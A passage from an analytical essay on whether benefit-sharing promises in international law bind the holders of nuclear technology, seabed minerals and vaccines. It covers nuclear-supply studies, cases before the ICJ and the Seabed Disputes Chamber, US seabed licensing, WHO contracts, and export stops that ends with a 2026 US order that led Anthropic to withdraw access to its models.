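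*Reputation and International Law*, a reply to the book, objects that Goldsmith and Posner had no good reason to dismiss reputation as a cause of compliance. The objection matters because a good reputation is itself an interest. A holder that breaks a promise may have to offer more in its next bargain, and a precise promise makes a breach easier to see. The wording of a promise can therefore change how much a holder loses by breaking it, even if the holder cares only about itself.

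### Who receives nuclear help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed over 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of states signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that suppliers help their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. He found very little support for the rival explanation that non-proliferation norms guide supply. On average, joining the NPT either made no difference to a state's chances of receiving help or reduced them. If Article IV determined who received help, NPT parties should have done better than other states, and a supplier's friendships should have mattered little.

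This is the best statistical evidence for the sceptics, but it has two limits. A cooperation agreement permits trade without guaranteeing any, so the number of agreements does not show how many reactors or how much fuel was supplied. The period also begins twenty years before the NPT entered into force, and the main suppliers tightened their conditions only after 1974, so an average over half a century could hide a later change.

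Studies of nuclear supply emphasize different interests. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* examined sensitive help, the kind most useful for making weapons. It found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and found no support in the data for economic motives. A study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, found that competition for customers shapes offers of civilian help at least as much as strategy does, and identified several deals with little or no strategic motive. The two findings are compatible, since a government may sell power reactors for profit and still be careful about who gets enrichment technology. But if "interests" include alliances, profits and fear of proliferation, they can explain almost any sale or refusal after the fact. The sceptics' claim is testable only if they specify the interest in advance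 and then check whether a legal duty explains anything that the interest does not.

Getmansky, in *Who Gets What from IOs?*, did something close to this for the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Her data cover 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, with 1,313 country-year observations. She measured each state's political distance from the United States, the largest donor, by how differently the two voted in the UN General Assembly. She then tested whether aid went to states that sat on the IAEA's board, which approves projects, and to states that had accepted the additional protocol on inspections.

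Being close to the United States did not by itself increase a state's chances of aid. A board seat or the additional protocol did, but only for states that voted very differently from the United States.

| Change, for a state far from US positions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Joins the IAEA board | About 10 percentage points more likely to receive aid |
| Brings the additional protocol into force | About 10 percentage points more likely to receive aid |
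| Holds one of the board's near-permanent seats (a state like South Africa) | 77% more aid (95% confidence interval 21% to 159%) |
| Brings the additional protocol into force (a state like Cuba) | 27% more aid (1% to 60%) |

In Getmansky's interpretation, donors use aid to win cooperation from states that would not otherwise cooperate. One of her examples is the United Arab Emirates, which received less than $100,000 a year before it signed the additional protocol in 2009 and about $456,000 that year. The country was also starting to build a nuclear power industry, so it had more to ask for.

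She found that aid also varied with factors other than politics. Among the states that received aid, poorer ones got more and were more likely to get help with health and farming. States that paid their expected share into the aid fund also received more. About 78% of country-years included some aid, so the political effects are adjustments to a programme that most members use.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) that the same programme was open even to states outside the NPT. Three of these, India, Israel and Pakistan, received about $24.6 million from 1997 to 2007, or roughly $750,000 per country per year, about as much as the average recipient got in 2007. That year, 62 states and territories without an additional protocol in force received $43.2 million, nearly half of all the aid.

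These figures count against the view that NPT membership earns a state its share, because the IAEA's statute makes all of the agency's members eligible. They are also hard for the sceptics to explain, because a rule of equal eligibility, run by an international staff, delivered benefits to states that the largest donor was trying to isolate. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria received more than $55 million over the same period, while the United States listed them as sponsors of terrorism and paid about a quarter of the programme's budget. The head of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. US law required the State Department to withhold part of its contribution because of aid to Cuba, but the aid continued.

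A sceptic can answer that the sums were small. An American government that wanted wide support for inspections could tolerate its adversaries receiving a few million dollars a year, but would not have tolerated them receiving a power reactor. Getmansky also suggests that the low stakes help explain why closeness to the United States matters less at the IAEA than at the International Monetary Fund.

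### Suppliers that made help depend on the treaty

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, uses case studies to argue that suppliers came to care about treaty membership. After India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the risks of nuclear help well known, most major suppliers made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements. The offer of technology persuaded several states to join the NPT.

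*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) reconstructs three decisions from diplomatic records. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered that there be "no arm twisting" of other states to join the NPT. After India's nuclear test, American officials singled out Italy and Japan, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Canada, whose technology had helped India, went further and announced in December 1974 that it would tighten its conditions for nuclear exports.

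Italy needed uranium and wanted American credit for new power plants. US officials hinted that ratifying the NPT would make both easier to get. In March 1975, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the Italians that he would seriously consider their request for uranium only after they ratified. Italy tried to avoid the choice by asking for a waiver that would keep its inspection agreement in force without the NPT, but the other governments refused. Italy ratified in May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

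Japan was harder to convince because the United States had just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the NPT. Japanese opponents of ratification cited the offer as proof that Japan could get fuel without joining. Nixon and Henry Kissinger had also secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. Kissinger had to reverse that advice. The United States added stricter inspection terms to the Egyptian and Israeli deals, which then stalled, and Japanese industry became convinced that its supplies depended on the NPT. Japan ratified in June 1976. South Korea had ratified in 1975, after Canada made the supply of reactors conditional on ratification. Many scholars had credited South Korea's decision to American pressure.

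These cases contradict the claim that legal form makes no difference, since Canada treated a party and a non-party differently. But Canada was threatening to withhold exports to get more states into the treaty, not carrying out a duty under Article IV, and it began doing so because the Indian test had changed its view of its own interests. Italy's benefit from joining was that it could keep buying what it already bought.

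Such a condition works only if buyers cannot turn to a supplier that doesn't impose it. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China press their customers to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt, for example, arranged Russian and Chinese help for its planned reactor at El Dabaa while refusing to conclude an additional protocol.

### What selection hides

O'Mahoney presents his cases as a challenge to Fuhrmann's finding that NPT membership did not attract help, but both may be right. When a threat to cut off supply succeeds, the buyer ratifies and the deliveries continue. A comparison of Italy's supplies before and after 1975 may therefore show no effect of membership, even though the supplies might have stopped if Italy had not ratified. The data would show the effect only if some states had refused to ratify and lost their fuel.

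The case studies have the opposite problem. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified, so their cases cannot show how often such threats fail. Politicians' explanations are also imperfect evidence, because a prime minister facing opponents of a treaty has reason to say foreign suppliers left him no choice. O'Mahoney's own work shows how easily historians can credit the wrong cause. The West German and Dutch parliaments approved the treaty before the Indian test, but earlier accounts held that American pressure after the test brought both countries in.

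The IAEA does not publish requests for aid or refusals, so Getmansky cannot tell whether a state that received nothing was refused or never applied. This probably explains why, for states very close to the United States, she finds that joining the board goes with a drop of about 70 percentage points in the chance of aid. These board members tend to be rich countries with advanced nuclear industries, which donate to the programme and do not apply. Her results for states far from the United States are more reliable, because they remain similar when she drops the half of the sample closest to it. But she still cannot tell whether the board favours such states or they apply more often once they have a seat.

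Selection also affects the other half of the NPT bargain, the promise not to build weapons. A state that never wanted a bomb gives up little by joining, so a low rate of weapons programmes among parties proves little about the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a 2016 attempt by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu to correct for this. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify in a given year and compared parties with similar states outside the treaty. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-parties and 1.14% for parties.

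The nearly sixfold difference is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the selection argument, in which treaties only record what states would have done anyway. But matching controls only for what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to hide it. CSIS reports that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but doubts that any statistical method can fully settle the question, because states do not join the NPT at random. Even if the treaty's ban does restrain non-holders, that is little evidence that its vaguer duty to share binds holders.

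### Why holders want a way out

A supplier may also refuse because it believes that peaceful help is dangerous. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same kind of data on cooperation agreements and found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that major suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help.

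Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) similarly linked the IAEA's technical cooperation to the development of weapons programmes. The case is stronger still for sensitive technology. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that transfers of such technology are an important cause of proliferation.

It is less certain whether ordinary help leads governments to want a bomb or whether those that already want one seek out training and equipment. Getmansky also found that states with weapons programmes were more likely to receive IAEA aid, though not in larger amounts. But eight of the ten states she put in that category already had nuclear weapons, so her result cannot show that aid led them to start their programmes.

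*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disputes the alarm about civilian nuclear power. It considers only states that generate nuclear electricity or are building reactors for it, a narrower group than all recipients of nuclear help. Such states might hold back from building weapons partly because they have more to lose if suppliers cut them off, as Italy feared in 1975. Gibbons responds to Fuhrmann differently, arguing that his line of research overlooks how many states joined the NPT to get technology, and that joining gives them more reason not to build a bomb later. If she is right, a supplier that refuses all help out of caution also gives up its best means of persuasion.

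A holder can accept Gibbons's argument and still want the right to refuse particular requests. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with a reactor at Arak, which it said would make medical isotopes. The United States and other members objected that the reactor could also produce plutonium for weapons, and the IAEA turned the request down. But American laboratories saw some risk in only 43 of the 1,565 project proposals they reviewed from 1998 to 2006, although for 97% of the proposals they had only the title to go on. The danger is therefore a good reason to make an exception for specific technologies or recipients, but not to leave every delivery to the holder's discretion.

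### How much of the sceptics' claim stands

The sceptics are right that keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a supplier would keep a hard one. Decades of IAEA training and equipment do not show that suppliers would honour a duty to deliver reactors. The sceptics are also largely right about Article IV. In these studies, suppliers choose their nuclear customers for strategic or commercial reasons, and it is hard to find one that made a burdensome delivery because the treaty required it. Even the debate between Fuhrmann and Gibbons is mostly about whether supply reduces the risk of proliferation, rather than what suppliers owe.

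The claim that holders' interests decide, whatever the legal form, is too strong. America's adversaries continued to receive modest aid because of the IAEA's eligibility rule. Whether Canada would sell depended on ratification. Holders had agreed to these rules or chosen to apply them, but once in place, the rules changed who received what.

The sceptics' theory also tends to overlook that the burden of a promise can change after the holder signs, as it would for a vaccine maker in a pandemic. A company may sign for the reasons sceptics give and later be bound to do something it would much rather not do. Whether it then delivers will depend partly on what it would lose by breaching the contract, which depends on who can bring a claim and how easily the company can get out of the contract.

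## Whether anyone can bring a claim, and whether holders can leave

The four views disagree first about what happens when a holder refuses to share benefits. Defenders of a general treaty promise rely on regular review and a habit of cooperation, so they don't need a court. Those who want specific duties also want a tribunal that can order performance. Supporters of contracts expect a company to stay bound even if its government withdraws. Sceptics predict that a holder with enough at stake will block the claim or leave, whatever it signed. Over the past decade, governments and companies have tried several of these approaches.

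### Claims under the NPT

The NPT has no clause on settling disputes. A state that thinks a supplier has broken Article IV must rely on general international law, which allows it to bring a case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if the supplier consents, to take countermeasures, or to withdraw from the treaty.

States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction for a single case, in a treaty, or through a standing declaration that accepts it in advance. Fewer than half of UN members have made such a declaration. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only Britain has one in force. France and the United States cancelled theirs, and Russia and China have none. Canada, Germany and Japan accept the court's jurisdiction with reservations, so a case against one of these suppliers is conceivable. The IAEA's statute also refers disputes about its interpretation to the ICJ, which could include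 disputes over the rules on technical cooperation, but it does not entitle any member to a particular amount of help.

The Marshall Islands, the only state that has taken nuclear powers to the ICJ over the NPT, sued about disarmament. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, as Article VI of the NPT requires. Six of the nine had not accepted the court's jurisdiction and did not agree to it for this case, leaving only the claims against Britain, India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them relied on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

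In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. For a dispute to exist, the defendant must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech it had given at a conference in Mexico two months before filing, in which it accused nuclear-armed states in general of failing to meet their legal obligations. The court found the speech too vague because it did not specify what Britain in particular had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president broke the tie.

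A state that was refused a reactor could meet this requirement by sending the supplier a letter. Lack of consent to the court's jurisdiction is a much bigger obstacle, and a state can withdraw consent it has already given. In February 2017, before the Marshall Islands had filed again, Britain narrowed its declaration while remaining in the NPT. Britain now requires six months' notice of any claim and excludes disputes connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part. A claim about an export that Britain had refused on proliferation grounds might well fall under this exclusion.

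The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in federal court. An appeals court ruled against it in 2017, holding that Article VI is not directly enforceable in American courts and that negotiating with other countries is a matter for the government. A foreign buyer who relied on "undertake to facilitate" in Article IV would probably get a similar answer. But neither the ICJ nor the American courts decided what good-faith negotiation requires or whether anyone had failed to do it. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a broad duty of effort is too vague for judges to apply, and the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion suggests that it is not.

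A state can lawfully respond to a breach without going to court by taking countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own duties. But it may suspend only duties that it owes to the state in breach, and under the NPT a non-holder owes its main duties to every party. If Norland refuses Sudland a reactor, Sudland cannot lawfully expel IAEA inspectors, because that would also injure states that did nothing wrong. It would have to suspend something it owes to Norland alone, such as a trade concession. Sudland would also risk committing a breach itself, because there is no court to confirm that Norland broke Article IV.

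A state that withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is freed from the restraint that holders care about most, so threatening to leave can give it some leverage. But leaving is a self-defeating way to obtain benefits, because most suppliers will not sell reactors to a state that has left. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, which it did in 2003. A foreign consortium was building two power reactors there at the time and later abandoned them unfinished.

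### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

UNCLOS offers claimants much more. Its Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, can hear several kinds of dispute about seabed mining. States accept the Chamber's jurisdiction when they join UNCLOS, and they must enforce its decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

| Who can be in dispute | About what |
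|---|---|
| Two states | The meaning or application of Part XI |
| A state and the Authority | A breach of Part XI or of the Authority's rules, or a misuse of the Authority's powers |
| The parties to a mining contract | The contract, or conduct by one party that harms the other |
| The Authority and a company seeking a contract | A refusal, or a legal problem in the negotiations |
| The Authority and a contractor or its sponsoring state | Damage caused by the Authority's wrongful acts |

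The main limit comes from Article 189 of UNCLOS, under which the Chamber can review the Authority's discretion only for excess or misuse of power. Under the same article, the Chamber cannot strike down the Authority's rules, but it can decide whether the Authority applied a rule in a way that breaks a contract or UNCLOS, and award damages.

For more than 31 years after UNCLOS entered into force, nobody sued anyone in the Chamber, and it produced only the 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor miners. Nauru, which was sponsoring NORI, prompted the request for the opinion because it feared it could not afford damages and wanted to know how far its liability went. The judges limited the sponsor's obligation to a duty of effort, but held that it must pass and enforce laws and cannot rely on its contract with the miner alone. They suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for cases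 where a miner cannot pay for the damage it causes and its sponsor has been careful.

The opinion took a fairly broad view of who may claim, suggesting that any party to UNCLOS might be entitled to compensation for environmental damage to the international seabed because each state owes all the others a duty to protect it. It did not discuss whether the same reasoning applies to a failure to share revenue or technology.

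### NORI and TOML v. the Authority

The first contentious case began on 5 June 2026, when NORI and TOML each sued the Authority. In 2025 their parent, The Metals Company, had applied through a third subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, for American permission to mine many of the areas under their exploration contracts. The Authority's Council responded that July by ordering an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaking their obligations.

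The Authority first asked all 21 of its contractors for information, and all replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of a breach. Its technical commission then chose two for closer attention. The judges' order in the NORI case, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), reproduces the three questions NORI received in March 2026. The commission asked whether NORI had helped, directly or indirectly, to appropriate seabed resources outside UNCLOS or planned to do so. It also asked whether NORI had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights in its contract area, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders.

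NORI did not answer these questions and instead asked for the legal basis of the inquiry and the criteria the commission would use. The commission's chair replied that she could not take a position until her colleagues next met. NORI's 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July, and it feared the inquiry would prevent an extension. It asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and block any findings until the case was over.

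The Authority argued that asking questions was an exercise of discretion, which the judges cannot review under Article 189. It also called the case premature because nobody had yet found any wrongdoing by NORI. NORI replied that it was challenging only the fairness of the procedure. On 18 July the Chamber unanimously accepted that distinction for the purposes of an interim order. The Authority may decide whether to investigate a contractor, but respect for due process is "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers".

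The Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the decision on the extension, and to explain its procedures and questions well enough for NORI to answer them. It did not suspend the inquiry or block its findings. Both sides had to cooperate and report back by 31 August. TOML obtained a parallel order on the same day as this one.

The Metals Company's *TMC welcomes unanimous decisions* (2026) presented the orders as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, while Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reported that the tribunal had ruled against a contractor trying to block an investigation. The legal scholar Ekaterina Antsygina gives a more balanced reading in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*. She points out that the companies failed to stop the inquiry but showed that contractors can get a court to review how the Authority treats them. The ruling on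 jurisdiction is provisional, though she thinks the judges are unlikely to reverse it.

The order came 43 days after NORI filed its case. Such speed could help a claimant during a shortage, when ordinary arbitration would take too long. But the Chamber grants interim orders only where there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. NORI met this test because a company that has lost its chance to be heard cannot easily get it back. A state waiting for its share of mining revenue would find the test much harder to meet, since the Authority could pay it later with interest. The Authority made a similar argument against NORI, that money could make up for any lost revenue.

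Soon after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Governments stressed that this was "not a sign of approval" of the company's conduct, according to Oceanographic. The inquiry continues, and the Council faces the same decision on TOML, whose contract expires on 11 January 2027. The Authority can still suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations.

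The main trial, which is still to come, may have to settle whether NORI and TOML are responsible for what their American sister company does. Company law normally treats subsidiaries of the same parent as separate legal persons. Judge Kriangsak Kittichaisaree noted in a declaration that the Chamber could examine whether the companies were misusing this separation to evade treaty obligations. If it finds no misuse, a parent company could keep its rights under the Authority in one subsidiary and seek to mine outside the Authority through another.

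Mining firms were therefore the first to use the court, and the states that UNCLOS promises a share of the benefits have yet to bring a case. Nauru, the sponsoring state, did take part, but on NORI's side, and its vice-president addressed the judges. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who called the suit "corporate bullying". Antsygina considers the suit both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and a way to strengthen the company's case for going through Washington.

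The companies had more reason than member states to bring the first claims. NORI had a valuable contract that was due to expire, and its parent company could pay for lawyers. Each of the Authority's 172 members has only a small stake in revenue that does not yet exist, and nobody has agreed on a formula for sharing it, so no payment is overdue. The Chamber's reasoning would help a member state only a little. If the Authority adopted a formula without hearing from that state, the state could complain, but Article 189 would probably prevent the judges from choosing a better formula.

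### How the United States can license mining from outside

Only parties to UNCLOS, the Authority, and the companies and other bodies that take part in the system can appear before the Chamber. The United States never joined UNCLOS, so no state can sue it there for ignoring the Authority. The Authority cannot sue The Metals Company USA there either, because that subsidiary has no contract with the Authority.

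The United States licenses seabed mining under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress intended it as an interim law until a treaty on seabed mining took effect for the country. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) grant an American company an exploration licence and then a permit for commercial recovery. It disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it. A licence excludes other Americans from a site but does not bind a foreign miner with a contract from the Authority for the same place.

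In 1980 Congress provided for benefit-sharing by taxing the minerals at 3.75% of an assumed value, which it set at a fifth of the market value of the metals in them. The tax therefore came to 0.75% of the metals' value, compared with the 5% that a miner could have opted to pay in its early years under the 1982 version of UNCLOS. The money was to go into a trust fund for sharing with other countries under a future treaty. But the tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything, so a company that mines under the Act today would owe other countries nothing.

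The law attracted little interest for decades. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. NOAA has since let companies apply for the licence and the permit in a single application, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). The Metals Company USA wants both for sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico.

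By September 2026 NOAA had certified the company's application to explore, an intermediate step before it can issue a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups sued, objecting that NOAA kept the supporting material from the public, including studies of the proposed work's effects. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that in November the company told investors it expected a decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December 2026. Mathlouthi says the United States has "begun to license" commercial recovery, which is slightly premature for this company.

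American courts can still block mining. At the end of November a federal court halted plans for mining in the Pacific because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered species, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law* (2026). That ruling followed an auction and seems to concern leases in American waters, not The Metals Company's application. The claimants in both lawsuits rely on American environmental and public-participation laws, neither of which gives a developing country a claim to a share of the metals.

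### Whether a state outside UNCLOS still owes anything

The United States maintains that Part XI does not bind it, either as a treaty or as customary law. Members of the Authority strongly disagree. *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* (Antsygina, 2026) reports that 39 of them and the 49-country African Group have reaffirmed that the Authority is the only internationally recognized body with jurisdiction over the international seabed.

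The legal argument is about the rule that nobody may appropriate the seabed or its resources. If this rule has become customary law, it also binds non-parties, except perhaps a state that has objected consistently from the beginning. Some scholars argue that a state can license mining without appropriating anything, as long as it does not claim to own the seabed or to have exclusive rights there, while others consider any mining outside the Authority to be appropriation. The stricter reading would make the mining unlawful, but it would not give Sudland a claim to a percentage of the proceeds.

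Environmental duties are harder to escape. Mathlouthi argues that they can be separated from UNCLOS's rules on who gets the minerals, and that duties to prevent pollution and assess its likely effects bind the United States as customary law. If so, a state that stays out of UNCLOS can avoid its benefit-sharing duties but is still responsible for any environmental damage it causes. A state that joined UNCLOS and then left would be in a weaker position than the United States, because it would still have to meet any financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a party.

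Since the Authority cannot take the United States to court, its Secretary-General has suggested asking the Chamber what the Authority's members must do. *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), a note from the International Seabed Authority, put the idea to the Assembly, in which all members sit. As Antsygina summarizes them, the proposed questions are whether the ban on appropriation has become customary law, how far members must refuse to recognize claims to the seabed, and how far they must refuse to recognize rights in minerals recovered outside Part XI. A strict answer could require members to stop their own insurers, refiners and metal traders from dealing with an American-licensed miner. That could make the business unprofitable even if the Chamber said nothing about American law.

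The Assembly discussed the proposal in July 2026 and was far from consensus, with objections to both its substance and its procedure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), members agreed only to compile their views, with Malta's help.

Another possibility is to go through the parent company's home state. The Metals Company is Canadian, and Canada is a party to UNCLOS. Article 139 requires parties to ensure that companies with their nationality, or under the effective control of their nationals, follow Part XI. On a broad reading, Canada would have to restrain the American subsidiary even though Canada sponsors none of the group's mining. Antsygina doubts that the drafters meant this, because UNCLOS gives non-sponsoring states no means of supervising the miner, and many legal systems do not let a government control a foreign subsidiary. Even if the broad reading is right, Canada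 would only have to make an effort to restrain the subsidiary.

For now, the Authority's best leverage over the company is the two contracts that NORI and TOML want to keep. The Authority has no power over US officials, but it can decide in a few weeks whether TOML keeps its site. This leverage lasts only while the company values its place in the system. If an American permit proved enough to sell the metal, the company could give up both contracts.

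### What the American exit did to the influenza contracts

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO, and left a year later. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the current year. The United States left with roughly $260 million unpaid, according to press reports at the time. The WHO has no practical way to collect this from a former member.

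The model SMTA2 contract does not require a company's home state to be a WHO member, and no SMTA2 is known to have ended because of the American exit. The American firm Quidel must still reserve the diagnostic kits it promised, subject to any exit terms in its own contract. American courts could still enforce an arbitrator's award against it, because the United States remains a party to the 1958 convention on such awards.

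This supports the view that a contract with a company can outlast a state's exit. A seabed contract depends more on states, because the miner loses its rights if its sponsoring state withdraws and no other state takes over. But the American exit was an easy test for the SMTA2, because no pandemic was under way and no company had to choose between the WHO and its own government. The companies that have promised the most vaccine, such as GSK, Sanofi and CSL Seqirus, are also based outside the United States.

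The American exit from the WHO may matter more for contracts that companies have not yet signed or will soon have to renegotiate. The WHO's leverage over companies comes from its network's virus samples, but the American government now has plenty of its own. H5N1 has been spreading among American dairy cattle since 2024, and federal laboratories hold samples of it. The United States also no longer has even a political commitment to share viruses with the network, which passes them to manufacturers. An American company that can get the virus it needs from its own government has little reason to sign a contract, or to accept a higher percentage at its next four-yearly review.

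## Whether a holder's own government can stop delivery

The government of the country where a company makes its product can forbid the export, even if the company has promised to share the benefit. Supporters of contracts expect a company's promise to hold when supply is short, while sceptics expect the home government to put its own country first. Governments have stopped or delayed deliveries of reactor fuel, of vaccines in two pandemics and, in June 2026, of AI models.

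### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to sell India all the enriched uranium that two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, would need for 30 years. India promised to run them only on American fuel and to admit inspectors. The agreement named the seller, the buyer and the product, so it was much more precise than Article IV of the NPT.

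India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a different reactor, but it turned the US Congress against nuclear exports to India. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 barred sales of reactor fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Existing customers had about two years to comply, and India refused.

Deliveries continued at first. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, split evenly over a shipment of 7.6 tons, and President Jimmy Carter approved it by executive order. The commission narrowly allowed another 16.8 tons in 1979 but unanimously refused about 38 tons in May 1980. Carter overrode the refusal. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block him, but the Senate let the sale through by two votes. The United States issued no further fuel licences after that.

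India argued that an American statute could not change an international agreement. International law supports this, since a state may not use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. But when a statute conflicts with an earlier agreement, American courts and officials follow the statute. India could respond only by threatening to treat its own duties as ended, including its duty to allow inspections at Tarapur. In July 1982 the two governments agreed that France, which had never promised India fuel, would supply it instead. France was able to do so because the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet require full inspections.

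### Vaccine in two pandemics

Governments delayed vaccine for poorer countries in the 2009 influenza pandemic with little need for export bans. Rich states had signed advance purchase agreements, which reserve a manufacturer's doses before a pandemic begins, and they bought nearly everything the industry could make. Some also insisted that factories on their own soil supply them first. Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Canada gave its contract to a domestic manufacturer because it feared other governments would restrict exports.

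In September 2009 the United States promised to donate 10% of its H1N1 vaccine to other countries. Production then fell behind, and in late October the government announced that Americans at high risk would be vaccinated first. WHO's first donated doses arrived in January 2010, about three months after vaccination began in the United States. By then the autumn wave had passed its peak in much of the Northern Hemisphere.

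The COVID-19 pandemic caused a much larger shortfall. COVAX, the international scheme that bought and distributed vaccine mainly for poorer countries, relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India. In late March 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports. Serum had delivered about 28 million doses to COVAX, which expected another 90 million from it by the end of April. In mid-May UNICEF, which handled deliveries, calculated that COVAX had shipped almost 65 million doses when it should have shipped at least 170 million. UNICEF expected the gap to reach 190 million doses in June.

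Serum resumed deliveries to COVAX only in late November 2021. The scheme had planned to supply two billion doses that year and delivered its billionth in January 2022. India's halt contributed to the shortfall, but other manufacturers were also late and rich countries had again bought most of the early supply.

The European Union also introduced export controls in January 2021, and Italy used them to stop about 250,000 vaccine doses bound for Australia. But the EU exempted doses for COVAX. A government can therefore protect its own supply without cutting off the poorest buyers, though the EU was under less pressure than India, which was reporting about 400,000 infections a day by early May.

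World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would have given COVAX's recipients little help. They generally prohibit export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve critical shortages of essential products, which probably covers what India did. Indian officials also denied imposing a formal ban, so a complainant would first have had to prove that one existed.

The United States relied more on priority orders. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require a company to fill a federal order before all others. The company can still export what is left. The Act also protects the company from liability if obeying the order makes it break another contract. In April 2021 the chief executive of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Joe Biden to release vaccine raw materials, which American manufacturers were getting first. A priority order can therefore delay production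 in a country that has no such law.

### WHO's place in the queue

The SMTA2 contracts are meant to prevent a repeat of 2009 by ensuring that WHO receives its doses at the same time as governments that pay for theirs. But in the contracts WHO signed with its first vaccine makers, Article 14 excuses any delay or failure caused by force majeure, which it defines to include embargo, requisition and acts of government. If the company's home government seizes the vaccine, the company has not breached its contract, and neither has the government, which did not sign it.

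WHO has asked its member states for assurances that they would let companies ship the promised doses. An assurance would make a seizure more embarrassing, but it would not give WHO a contractual claim against the government. If the state where a company is based requires a permit, UNIDROIT's model contract rules normally require the company to apply for it, so the company cannot simply wait for its government to refuse.

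Suppose a manufacturer in Norland makes 10 million doses a week and owes WHO the usual 10%. It has also sold 60 million doses to Norland and 100 million to other governments. If it divides its output as promised, WHO has 6 million doses after six weeks. If Norland takes its 60 million first, WHO has none by then. To catch up over the next six weeks, the company would have to double WHO's share to 20% while the other governments were demanding their late doses.

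Those governments may have stronger claims. In April 2021 the European Commission sued AstraZeneca in a Brussels court for delivering far less vaccine than planned. The contract required only "best reasonable efforts", but in June the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. WHO's model contract sets no penalty for late delivery, so a manufacturer short of vaccine would have good reason to supply those governments before WHO.

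### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

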